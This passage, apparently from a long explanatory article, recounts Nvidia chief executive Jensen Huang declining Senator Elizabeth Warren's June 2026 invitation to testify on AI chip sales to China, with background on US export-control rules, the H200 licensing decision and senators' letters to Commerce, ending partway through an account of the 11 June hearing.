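# Jensen Huang's refusal to testify to the Senate on Nvidia's chip sales to China, June 2026

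## Chip export rules and the Senate Banking Committee

In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about export controls and the company's business in China. Huang declined and offered to host senators at Nvidia's headquarters instead, and the committee held its hearing on 11 June without him. Six months later the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, asked Huang to appear and threatened him with a subpoena. Huang testified on 3 December 2026.

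US export controls forbid the sale of certain technology abroad or require a government licence for it. The government changed its controls on AI chips several times in the year before Huang refused to testify.

### AI chips and the controls of 2022

Huang and two partners founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia turned its investment towards AI. Training and running advanced AI models both require a very large number of simultaneous calculations, which Nvidia's chips can perform. Only a few companies can manufacture the chips, and memory and factory capacity have lagged behind demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Selling a chip to a Chinese buyer may therefore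 mean that an American buyer has to wait, and part of the later rules addresses this.

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose as limiting the computing power Chinese companies could obtain for the most advanced AI models, which have military as well as civilian uses. Because the same chip can serve either use, the controls are based mainly on the chip's speed and who is buying it.

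### How a licence works

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as part of a defence authorisation bill. The Act authorises a list of controlled items, a ban on unauthorised exports and a system of licences. It leaves the decisions to the executive branch, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determines which chips go on the list, which destinations need a licence and how officials weigh an application.

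A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS, which decides together with other reviewing agencies. The outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of sale. Officials begin with no default answer under "case-by-case review", while a "presumption of denial" means they will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that can receive controlled goods only under individual licensing requirements. It lists organisations for activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

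BIS can move a product from one review policy to another without a vote in Congress. It also does not have to consult the public first, because the 2018 Act exempts such rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure. Licence data are confidential, but Congress kept a right to see them. BIS provides them when the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023).

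### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Alper (2025) reported in *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* that the H200 was then Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip. The announcement followed months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that October. In his written testimony a year later, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. This describes the licensing procedure accurately but omits his lobbying.

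Trump required 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China to go to the US government. He called the payment a tariff, and it is formally one. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the relaxed licensing policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips bound for China therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government charges 25% on them before they are exported. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the arrangement. Charging at import also avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

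The licence terms came five weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and it moves data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. (Total processing performance is, roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.) The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

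- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or take factory capacity away from chips for US customers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent US laboratory will test the chips before they leave, though a sample from each batch is enough.

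The laboratory test can establish how fast a chip is, but the government relies largely on declarations by the exporter and the buyer to determine who will use it once it is in a Chinese data centre. BIS says it will routinely check the certificates.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau, defended the change by arguing that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Democrats and advocates of a harder line on China had already objected that Beijing could use the chips to strengthen its military. Nvidia replied that every sale would still need a licence and that China's share would be small compared with what US customers had already bought.

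### The May summit and the subsidiary loophole

Trump met Xi again in May 2026, this time in China, and Huang flew on Air Force One. The licensing policy had changed in January, and BIS had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips by 11 May. The congressional news service Legis1 reports that Trump lifted restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales in May, but the published rules do not support this.

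Commerce moved to tighten controls at the end of the month. Since 17 November 2023, US rules had required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the order came from a subsidiary elsewhere. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, included the same requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and Commerce did not say whether the requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A seller could argue that it needed no licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia.

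The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) ruled out that argument on 31 May, five days before Warren's letter to Huang and eleven before the hearing. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed the 2023 requirement, which had stayed in force throughout. On that reading, some sales made during the year of confusion may have been unlawful. The number is unclear, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, though orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, had surged over the year. The guidance also let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep using them until further notice.

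### What Washington approved and what China accepted

BIS has approved far more chips for sale to China than have shipped. The fullest figures on approvals come from the House of Representatives. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of its Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 Act to publish licence data for Nvidia and its rival AMD. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

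Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that the approvals ran to 11 May 2026 and covered 21 applications. Applicants sought 948,950 chips for the internet company Alibaba and its affiliates, and BIS approved 75,000. BIS approved the full amounts requested for Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four companies are on the US Department of War's list of Chinese Military Companies, which is separate from the Entity List. Together they account for nearly a third of the approved chips.

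Kessler may have hurried the process. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said he pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

Shipments came much later. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By then Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology, had also restricted imports of the chip that Washington had just released. In August China let in a first, limited number for ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent, but most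 of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, who ran the company in November between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

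The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would work out to $4,000 each, far below the tens of thousands of dollars that an H200 costs. Either the estimate of the stock is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of it as sales. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips stored there already count as exported. The chips running in mainland China under licence by late 2026 were probably a small fraction of the number approved.

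### The rules in December 2026

The latest change came while Huang was under pressure to testify. A new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and dealt mainly with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips in another country without taking possession of them. Although BIS is responsible for export controls, it stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

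The rule requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, roughly that of 760 H200s at the chip's published speed. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, meaning that controlled products reach buyers or countries the government did not authorise. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the administration stopped enforcing it.

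Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes lists no change to the January policy on the H200, so that policy appears to still be in force. That would leave the following rules for Nvidia's main products.

| Sale | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or a comparable chip, to a buyer in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review on the January 2026 conditions |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to a buyer in China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
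| Advanced AI chips to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Advanced AI chips for a data centre above the threshold for Chinese customers | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |
| Advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence needed since 19 November 2026, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers |

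### Why a banking committee

The Senate's standing rules give the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs jurisdiction over export controls, as well as banks and monetary policy. In the House, the Committee on Foreign Affairs handles export controls. An export-control amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June names these two committees as the "appropriate congressional committees". Huang finally appeared at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

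A committee's chair comes from the majority party and sets its agenda. Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired the Banking Committee throughout 2026. Warren, of Massachusetts, was the ranking member, meaning the minority party's senior member on the committee. She could request licence data from BIS, question witnesses and invite people to testify, but she could not force anyone to come.

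Declining an invitation to testify carries no legal penalty, whereas defying a subpoena is the offence of contempt of Congress. In her letter, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang to Testify* (2026), Warren asked Huang to confirm his attendance by 8 June and mentioned no consequence if he did not.

The committee has since authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Lutnick is the top official in the licensing system because his department includes BIS.

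## December 2025 to March 2026: private meetings and the first call to testify

On 3 December 2025, six months before she sent Huang a written invitation, Warren called for him to testify in public. Huang had come to the Capitol that day to meet Republican members of the Banking Committee behind closed doors. He also met Trump, who had not yet announced whether Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

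### The closed-door meeting of 3 December

*Nvidia CEO to Meet Senate Banking Panel GOP Next Week* (Pietsch, 2025) cited a Punchbowl News report that "other key industry stakeholders" would join Huang and the Republicans. No full list of attendees is public. Mike Rounds of South Dakota described the discussion to reporters afterwards. John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican on the committee, said he had skipped it. The meeting excluded Democrats, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025).

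Most of the senators who attended declined to discuss the meeting, so the fullest account of Huang's case comes from what he told reporters beforehand. He said he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". He said he shared the concerns about selling AI chips to China but did not believe that restrictions had slowed Chinese progress. He also argued that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could, because the Chinese would not accept deliberately weakened ones.

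Rounds told reporters that the group had discussed the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the much faster Blackwell line (Reilly, 2025, *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators*). Huang said he had also told lawmakers that separate AI rules in each state would slow the technology's development (Reuters, 2025, *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls*).

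The National (2025) reported that Huang also pressed committee members to drop a provision that would make it harder for Nvidia to sell chips to China. Warren later criticised him for lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which she and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks had introduced in November to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Huang was therefore publicly endorsing priority for American buyers while opposing a bill that would have made it law.

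His claim that restrictions had not slowed China was open to dispute. In a letter to Lutnick dated the same day, Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, noted that the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Both statements could be true if Chinese companies had kept advancing despite a shortage of chips, but they would presumably have advanced faster with more chips.

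Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 if Washington allowed its export, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). His doubt proved justified when Beijing later restricted imports.

Rounds called the meeting "a very healthy discussion" and said senators remained open to a wide range of policies. When a reporter asked whether Nvidia's interests were fully aligned with US national security, Rounds did not answer yes or no, but said that Nvidia was not then selling chips in China, would love to compete there again one day and recognised that export controls mattered. Kennedy said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China, and that Huang had "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost" and wanted more.

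Warren complained that Huang would rather "lobby Republicans in secret" than explain himself. She wanted him to testify "publicly and under oath" about why Nvidia wished to favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the same chips. She also criticised him for seeking to override state laws that protect children, renters and working families from exploitation by AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

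### Warren's floor speech of 11 December

In their letter of 3 December, Warren and Kim had urged Lutnick not to approve H200 sales to China. They pointed out that in November the Justice Department had charged people with trying to smuggle the same chips there. They asked him no questions and set no deadline. Five days later Trump announced that he would allow the sales.

The Justice Department had announced hours earlier that it had shut down another network smuggling H200s to China. Warren focused on this timing in a Senate floor speech on 11 December, asking whether Trump would "muzzle his own Justice Department" to hide the risks of his decision. She called for Huang and Lutnick to testify and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation restricting chip exports.

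Warren said Trump had made the deal because "money talks" in his administration. As evidence she cited Huang's attendance at a $1 million-a-plate dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, and Nvidia's later donations towards a new White House ballroom, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio. This evidence shows that Huang had access to Trump and that Nvidia gave money to a project Trump cared about, but not that either was why Trump made the deal. Warren called them "the most obvious possible reasons". Only Huang, Trump and their staffs knew what the two men had said to each other, which was a good reason to question Huang under oath.

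Responding to her point about smuggling, White House spokesman Kush Desai said there was an obvious difference between chips smuggled to unknown buyers and chips exported to named users after national security inspections, Alper reported. The distinction is partly fair, but the Justice Department had been concerned about the chips as well as the smugglers. It had described the chips as "integral to modern military applications", and a licence does not change what a chip can do. A licence is useful only if officials choose the buyers well, and BIS later approved sales to four companies on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies.

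Nvidia accused the administration's critics of "pushing the same end" as America's foreign competitors, saying both would leave large commercial markets to foreign suppliers. It did not say whether Huang would testify. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters.

### The Democrats' letters

The day after the speech, Warren and six other Democratic senators sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers within a week, by 19 December. Kim signed again, as did Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, they asked among other things:

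- how many H200s the administration planned to approve for China, and over what period;
- how it would make sure American buyers came first if the chips ran short;
- which laws authorised the 25% charge;
- how Lutnick would keep the chips from users linked to China's military, and whether he would approve a licence for DeepSeek;
- whether agencies had consulted one another before Trump decided, and what position each had taken;
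- whether Lutnick or other senior Commerce officials had met or spoken to Huang, with a list of the meetings and topics.

An answer to the last item would have given senators some of what they hoped to learn from Huang's testimony, but Lutnick was not legally required to provide one.

On 22 December, three days after the deadline, Warren and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Kessler at BIS. This time the request was binding, because the Export Control Reform Act gives them a right to licensing information. That right covers applications, approvals, the conditions attached to them and the evidence behind each decision, according to the Office of Congressman Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025).

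Warren and Meeks asked for information on the H200 decision by 12 January 2026, and asked Kessler to brief their committees before he approved any H200 licence. They argued that such licences would conflict with the Act, in which Congress had declared a policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They also wrote that the H200 decision was part of a pattern, because in November Kessler had approved tens of thousands of advanced chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates despite both countries' close ties to China.

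### The Warren-Banks letter of March 2026

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Republicans responded first, calling for "stronger and more creative approaches to export enforcement" in a letter to Lutnick dated 20 March (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). They argued that better safeguards against diversion would let American companies sell with greater peace of mind and open new markets.

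Warren and Banks wrote to Lutnick three days later. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, quoted two remarks Huang had made to reporters in May 2025. He said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be putting one in a pocket or backpack. He also said that Nvidia's customers knew diversion was not allowed and wanted to keep buying its technology, so "they monitor themselves very carefully".

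The senators wrote that these statements "were contradicted by reporting available at the time and potentially misled U.S. officials". They gave three examples:

- Singaporean authorities were already investigating chip diversion.
- Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, had risen by more than 3,000% in a year.
- The Wall Street Journal had reported on Chinese engineers arriving in Malaysia with hard drives.

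The Singapore investigation is the strongest of these examples. Bloomberg had reported it in March 2025, two months before Huang spoke, and an official inquiry into Nvidia chip shipments is hard to reconcile with "no evidence". The Malaysian examples are weaker. The surge in imports could reflect diversion or a boom in building data centres. Hard drives carry data, so the engineers' luggage suggests that Chinese companies were using chips in Malaysia, not that they were moving the chips to China. For both Malaysian examples, the senators cited an article published two days after Huang's remarks were reported.

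Warren and Banks also had to connect Huang's remarks to journalists with licensing officials' decisions. They noted that he had been lobbying against export restrictions at the time, and that his denials appeared to be "part of a public relations posture designed to protect Nvidia's export licenses". They concluded that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. They did not name an official who had believed Huang or a licence that had depended on his word. Their claim that he "potentially" misled officials is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that he did so.

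Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had sold China both H200s and B200s, a Blackwell chip that no customer there could legally buy. The senators also argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting its chips, it was "extremely implausible" that it could control who used the chips it shipped directly to China. They reminded Lutnick that under BIS guidance, "self-blinding", or avoiding information that might reveal a violation, does not protect a company from liability and makes the offence worse.

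They asked Lutnick to take three steps:

1. Pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. BIS would reauthorise none until it had checked the users independently and in person, confirmed that controls against diversion were adequate and made sure that Nvidia had strengthened its compliance programme.
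2. Require binding commitments about the end user, open to independent audit, in all future applications to sell advanced Nvidia chips to Southeast Asian intermediaries. A verified breach would automatically cost the exporter its licence.
3. Determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made materially false or misleading statements about diversion to federal officials or the public, and whether those statements had influenced licensing in a way that warranted further investigation or referral.

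The first step would have affected less of the trade in Southeast Asia than it appears to. Under BIS's enforcement of the rules at the time, many sales to non-Chinese buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore needed no licence, so there was often no licence to suspend. The senators set no deadline for a reply and did not ask Huang to testify.

Nvidia responded through the press. A spokesperson told Nellis, of Reuters, that "strict compliance is a top priority" and that the administration's critics were unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors on US entity lists. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*, the company called diversion "a losing proposition", because it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and described enforcement as "rigorous and effective". In both statements, Nvidia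 neither repeated nor defended Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion.

### What each request produced

| Request | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang to testify (3 and 11 December 2025) | None | No appearance until 3 December 2026, at the chair's request |
| Lutnick to testify (11 December) | None | No appearance before the Banking Committee in the following year |
| Answers to twelve questions (12 December) | 19 December 2025 | No known reply |
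| H200 licensing information (22 December) | 12 January 2026 | No documents known to have been provided |
| Briefing for both committees (22 December) | Before any H200 licence | No known briefing |
| Licence review, new conditions and inquiry into Huang's remarks (23 March 2026) | None | Press statements from Nvidia; no known reply from Commerce |

The evidence that Commerce did not reply is indirect. On 11 February 2026, after both deadlines had passed, Warren's office listed the December letters in the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026), which mentioned "resistance from the Trump Administration" but no reply. Commerce could have provided confidential licensing data privately. But in May, Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, was still asking Lutnick how many H200s the department had licensed (Office of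 Senator Coons, 2026). In November 2026, lawmakers asked the administration in a letter to preserve its records of Huang's meetings with senior officials (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Coons questioned Lutnick about the H200 in person on 22 April, when Lutnick testified before the Senate Appropriations subcommittee that handles Commerce's budget. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, issued on 1 June, the two Democrats were still calling for Lutnick to appear before their own committee.

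Some of the information became public in other ways. The January licensing rule addressed the senators' question about priority for American buyers, and licence data that Brian Mast released in November 2026 showed how many chips had been approved.

Any pause in licensing after the March letter did not last, since Nvidia was selling licensed chips to China again by the autumn. In November 2026, BIS extended licensing to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which was the closest step to what Warren and Banks wanted in Southeast Asia. No public evidence connects that decision to their letter.

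## June and July 2026: the invitation, the refusal and the hearing without Huang

Warren had written to the Commerce Department in December and March. In June 2026 she wrote to Nvidia, first to its top lawyer and one of its directors, and three days later to Huang.

### The letter to Nvidia's board, 1 June

On Monday 1 June, the day after BIS issued its guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, Warren sent questions to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Brooke Seawell, the chair of its board's audit committee. She told them that recent smuggling prosecutions raised "serious questions about NVIDIA's compliance practices", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026).

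Quartz reported that the cases she cited involved $160 million in H200s and older H100s, millions of dollars' worth of graphics processors that went through Malaysia and Thailand, and $510 million in diverted servers. She also cited Culper Research, a short-seller, which profits when a company's share price falls. Culper alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

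Warren argued that these allegations undermined Huang's public claims that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which he made in May 2025, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market had "dropped to zero".

The prosecutions give strong grounds to doubt the first claim, at least if Huang still held to it in 2026. They do not contradict the second, because Nvidia could have stopped selling AI chips in China while Chinese companies kept obtaining them elsewhere. Culper's figure would count against the spirit of Huang's claim, but Culper stood to gain if investors believed it. The figure also includes sales through intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful.

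Warren asked whether the audit committee:

- considered the alleged diversion a material legal or regulatory risk;
- had evaluated Nvidia's compliance with export controls since the Super Micro indictment in March;
- had carried out any independent evaluation of its compliance programmes.

A risk is "material" if a reasonable investor would want to know about it, so the first question was partly about what Nvidia had told its shareholders. In the text of the letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, Warren cited Nvidia's annual report and BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance. The guidance tells exporters to look into "red flags", or signs that a buyer may not be the real user. Nvidia is not known to have answered publicly.

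Two days later Warren said on CNBC's *Squawk Box* that American companies profited from selling to China but that the chip trade "undermines our long-term security". She described the products as "chips that are actually used for military purposes".

### Warren's invitation, 4 June

In a letter of three short paragraphs dated Thursday 4 June, Warren (2026) invited Huang to appear at "a public hearing regarding artificial intelligence" in the Dirksen Senate Office Building on 11 June. She wrote that this would give him an opportunity to testify about Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China. He would have five minutes for oral testimony, then take questions from the senators present.

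The letter gave Huang one week's notice of the hearing. Warren asked him to confirm by Monday 8 June, which left him four days, including a weekend. Her office made the invitation public on 5 June, so he had one working day to consider it before reporters knew.

Warren did not mention an oath, but on 9 June TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reported that she had asked him to appear under oath to explain how Nvidia's chips reached Chinese buyers and whether they ended up in military applications. TNW also quoted her as writing, in her letter to Huang, that chips exported to China "are also being used for military purposes". That sentence is not in the letter. It closely resembles her remark on CNBC and may have come from there.

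The mistake is understandable, because Warren did want Huang under oath. She had said so in December, and at the hearing she complained that he would not repeat his claims under oath, but she had not made it a condition of the invitation. The letter included none of her difficult questions, but Nvidia's general counsel had received a list of the allegations three days earlier, so Huang's staff would have had a good idea of what she planned to ask.

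### Huang's reply, 6 June

Huang answered on Saturday 6 June, two days before the deadline (Huang, 2026). He thanked Warren for contacting him about the hearing, "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". He wrote that he was "unable to attend" but was glad the committee was looking at these subjects.

The rest of the letter described Nvidia's contribution to the United States. He wrote that the company had delivered the first AI supercomputer to American researchers more than a decade earlier and had since worked to keep the country's researchers, startups and businesses at the forefront of AI. He said Nvidia was proud to help by creating skilled jobs, "reindustrializing the country" and strengthening economic and national security.

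He ended by inviting Warren, or any of her colleagues on the committee, to visit the company's head office in Santa Clara, California, and discuss its technology, "the American AI ecosystem" and how Nvidia could support US leadership.

Huang did not explain why he was unable to attend or suggest another date. He also did not mention China or export controls, the two subjects Warren had invited him to testify about.

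Several news outlets described his offer as a tour, a word he had not used. TNW wrote in its headline that he had "offered a tour of headquarters instead", although the article quoted his actual words. Domino Theory reported that he had invited Warren "for a tour" and used the word "ducks" in its headline. Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, reported more accurately that he had proposed a visit to Santa Clara instead of the hearing.

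The change of word made the offer sound more dismissive than it was, since Huang had proposed a discussion and a senator could have used it to ask him about China. But a discussion would still have been a poor substitute for testimony, because there would have been no public transcript and other senators could not have followed up on his answers. The topics Huang suggested also left out the ones Warren cared about. No senator is known to have accepted the offer.

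### Warren's answer, 8 June

Warren published Huang's letter on the day of her deadline and said in a statement that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum". She said that if he had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a trip to meet Xi, he should be able to find time for Congress. Her staff had asked Nvidia for dates and times when he could speak to the committee "in an open setting", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026).

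The request for other dates was more useful than the comparison with his travels, because it let Nvidia propose a day that suited Huang if he had a conflict on 11 June. Nvidia is not known to have proposed one, and Huang did not testify that summer.

The comparison has some force, though, because Huang had not been due to travel to China with Trump and joined the trip at very short notice. A person familiar with the events told Semafor that Trump saw reports of Huang's absence, called him that morning and said he wanted him to come. Huang then flew to Alaska to board Air Force One. He could evidently rearrange his schedule within hours for the president, who also decides whether Nvidia may sell to China. Warren, as ranking member, had far less to offer or threaten him with.

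### Reactions to the refusal

Nvidia had not commented on the invitation when Quartz reported it, and Huang's letter remained the company's main public response. Republicans on the committee do not appear to have criticised or defended him for declining. Warren was the only senator to sign the invitation and the statement of 8 June. Kim, Schumer and other Democrats who had signed her earlier letters are not known to have commented separately on the refusal.

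Commentators disagreed about how much the refusal mattered. TNW wrote that it was "not unusual for a tech CEO" but that "the optics are sharp", partly because Warren was challenging the same companies the administration was courting for investment. It also noted that Huang sat on Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology while declining to answer a senator's questions about technology.

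TNW also suggested that the committee's choice between a subpoena and Huang's counterproposal would show how far Congress was willing to go. This overstated Warren's options, because she could not issue a subpoena without Republican support, and Scott showed no sign in June of wanting one.

Legis1 went further and wrote that the refusal suggested Nvidia "had something to hide", or at least preferred not to defend its lobbying in public. The second explanation is more plausible, but absence from one hearing is weak evidence for either. A chief executive with nothing to hide could still see little benefit in answering hostile questions on television.

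### The case for declining

The only reason Huang gave was that he was unable to attend. The circumstances suggest several others, though neither he nor Nvidia is known to have put them forward:

- **Notice.** A week is not long for the head of one of the world's largest companies to clear a day and prepare to answer questions about export law and several criminal cases.
- **Who was asking.** The invitation came from the minority, and the chair had not joined it. By accepting, Huang would have helped the senior Democrat turn a Republican hearing into one about Nvidia.
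- **The subject.** The title promised a hearing on innovation, affordability and American dominance. The four people who did testify came from a trade association and three research organisations, so Huang would have been the only company executive at the table.
- **Legal risk.** Warren had just asked Nvidia's board about the accuracy of his public statements. Prosecutors, shareholders and short-sellers could all have made use of a careless answer.

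Herald Business reported that the hearing was widely seen as designed to press Nvidia on how its chips reached China indirectly. Warren wanted that, but the hearing's title and the choice of witnesses suggest that Scott had planned something broader. Warren herself spoke about electricity prices, debt and jobs before she turned to Nvidia.

The short notice is a good reason for missing the 11 June hearing but not for failing to offer another date. The breadth of the hearing is a weaker reason, because Warren had told Huang which part concerned him and the committee has jurisdiction over export controls. Any public testimony carries legal risk, including the testimony he gave in December.

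The best explanation for Huang's conduct is who invited him. He declined the ranking member's invitation and later appeared at the chair's invitation, although by then he also faced the threat of a subpoena.

He may also have wanted to avoid the public attention a Senate hearing would bring to his sales in China. People familiar with conversations between Huang and Trump before the May trip told Semafor that the two had discussed how Huang's presence in Beijing could invite unwanted scrutiny. One of those people said that if Huang had stayed at home, everyone would have been spared "awkward conversations" about the chips.

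### The hearing of 11 June

Four witnesses appeared, according to Legis1:

- Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with 80 member companies. It supported a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create a single federal framework for AI.
- David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He had been a State Department official under Trump and had served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025.
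- Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank that generally favours free markets.
- Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that build it.

The witnesses could discuss whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China, but none could speak for Nvidia or tell senators what Huang had said to Trump or what his company knew about its customers.

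Warren began with the economy, saying that residential electricity prices had risen more than 16% since Trump took office and that AI companies were borrowing "upwards of a trillion dollars" for data centres, chips and other infrastructure. If they could not repay the debt, she said, the losses could spread through private lenders to the large banks. She also wanted to tax AI and spend the money on free education, apprenticeships and new jobs.

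She then raised what she called "one other issue", Nvidia. "I invited NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang to testify at this hearing," she said. "He refused to join us." She accused the company of lobbying for "a blank check" to sell advanced chips to China and listed what Huang and Nvidia had done to win Trump's favour:

- Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration.
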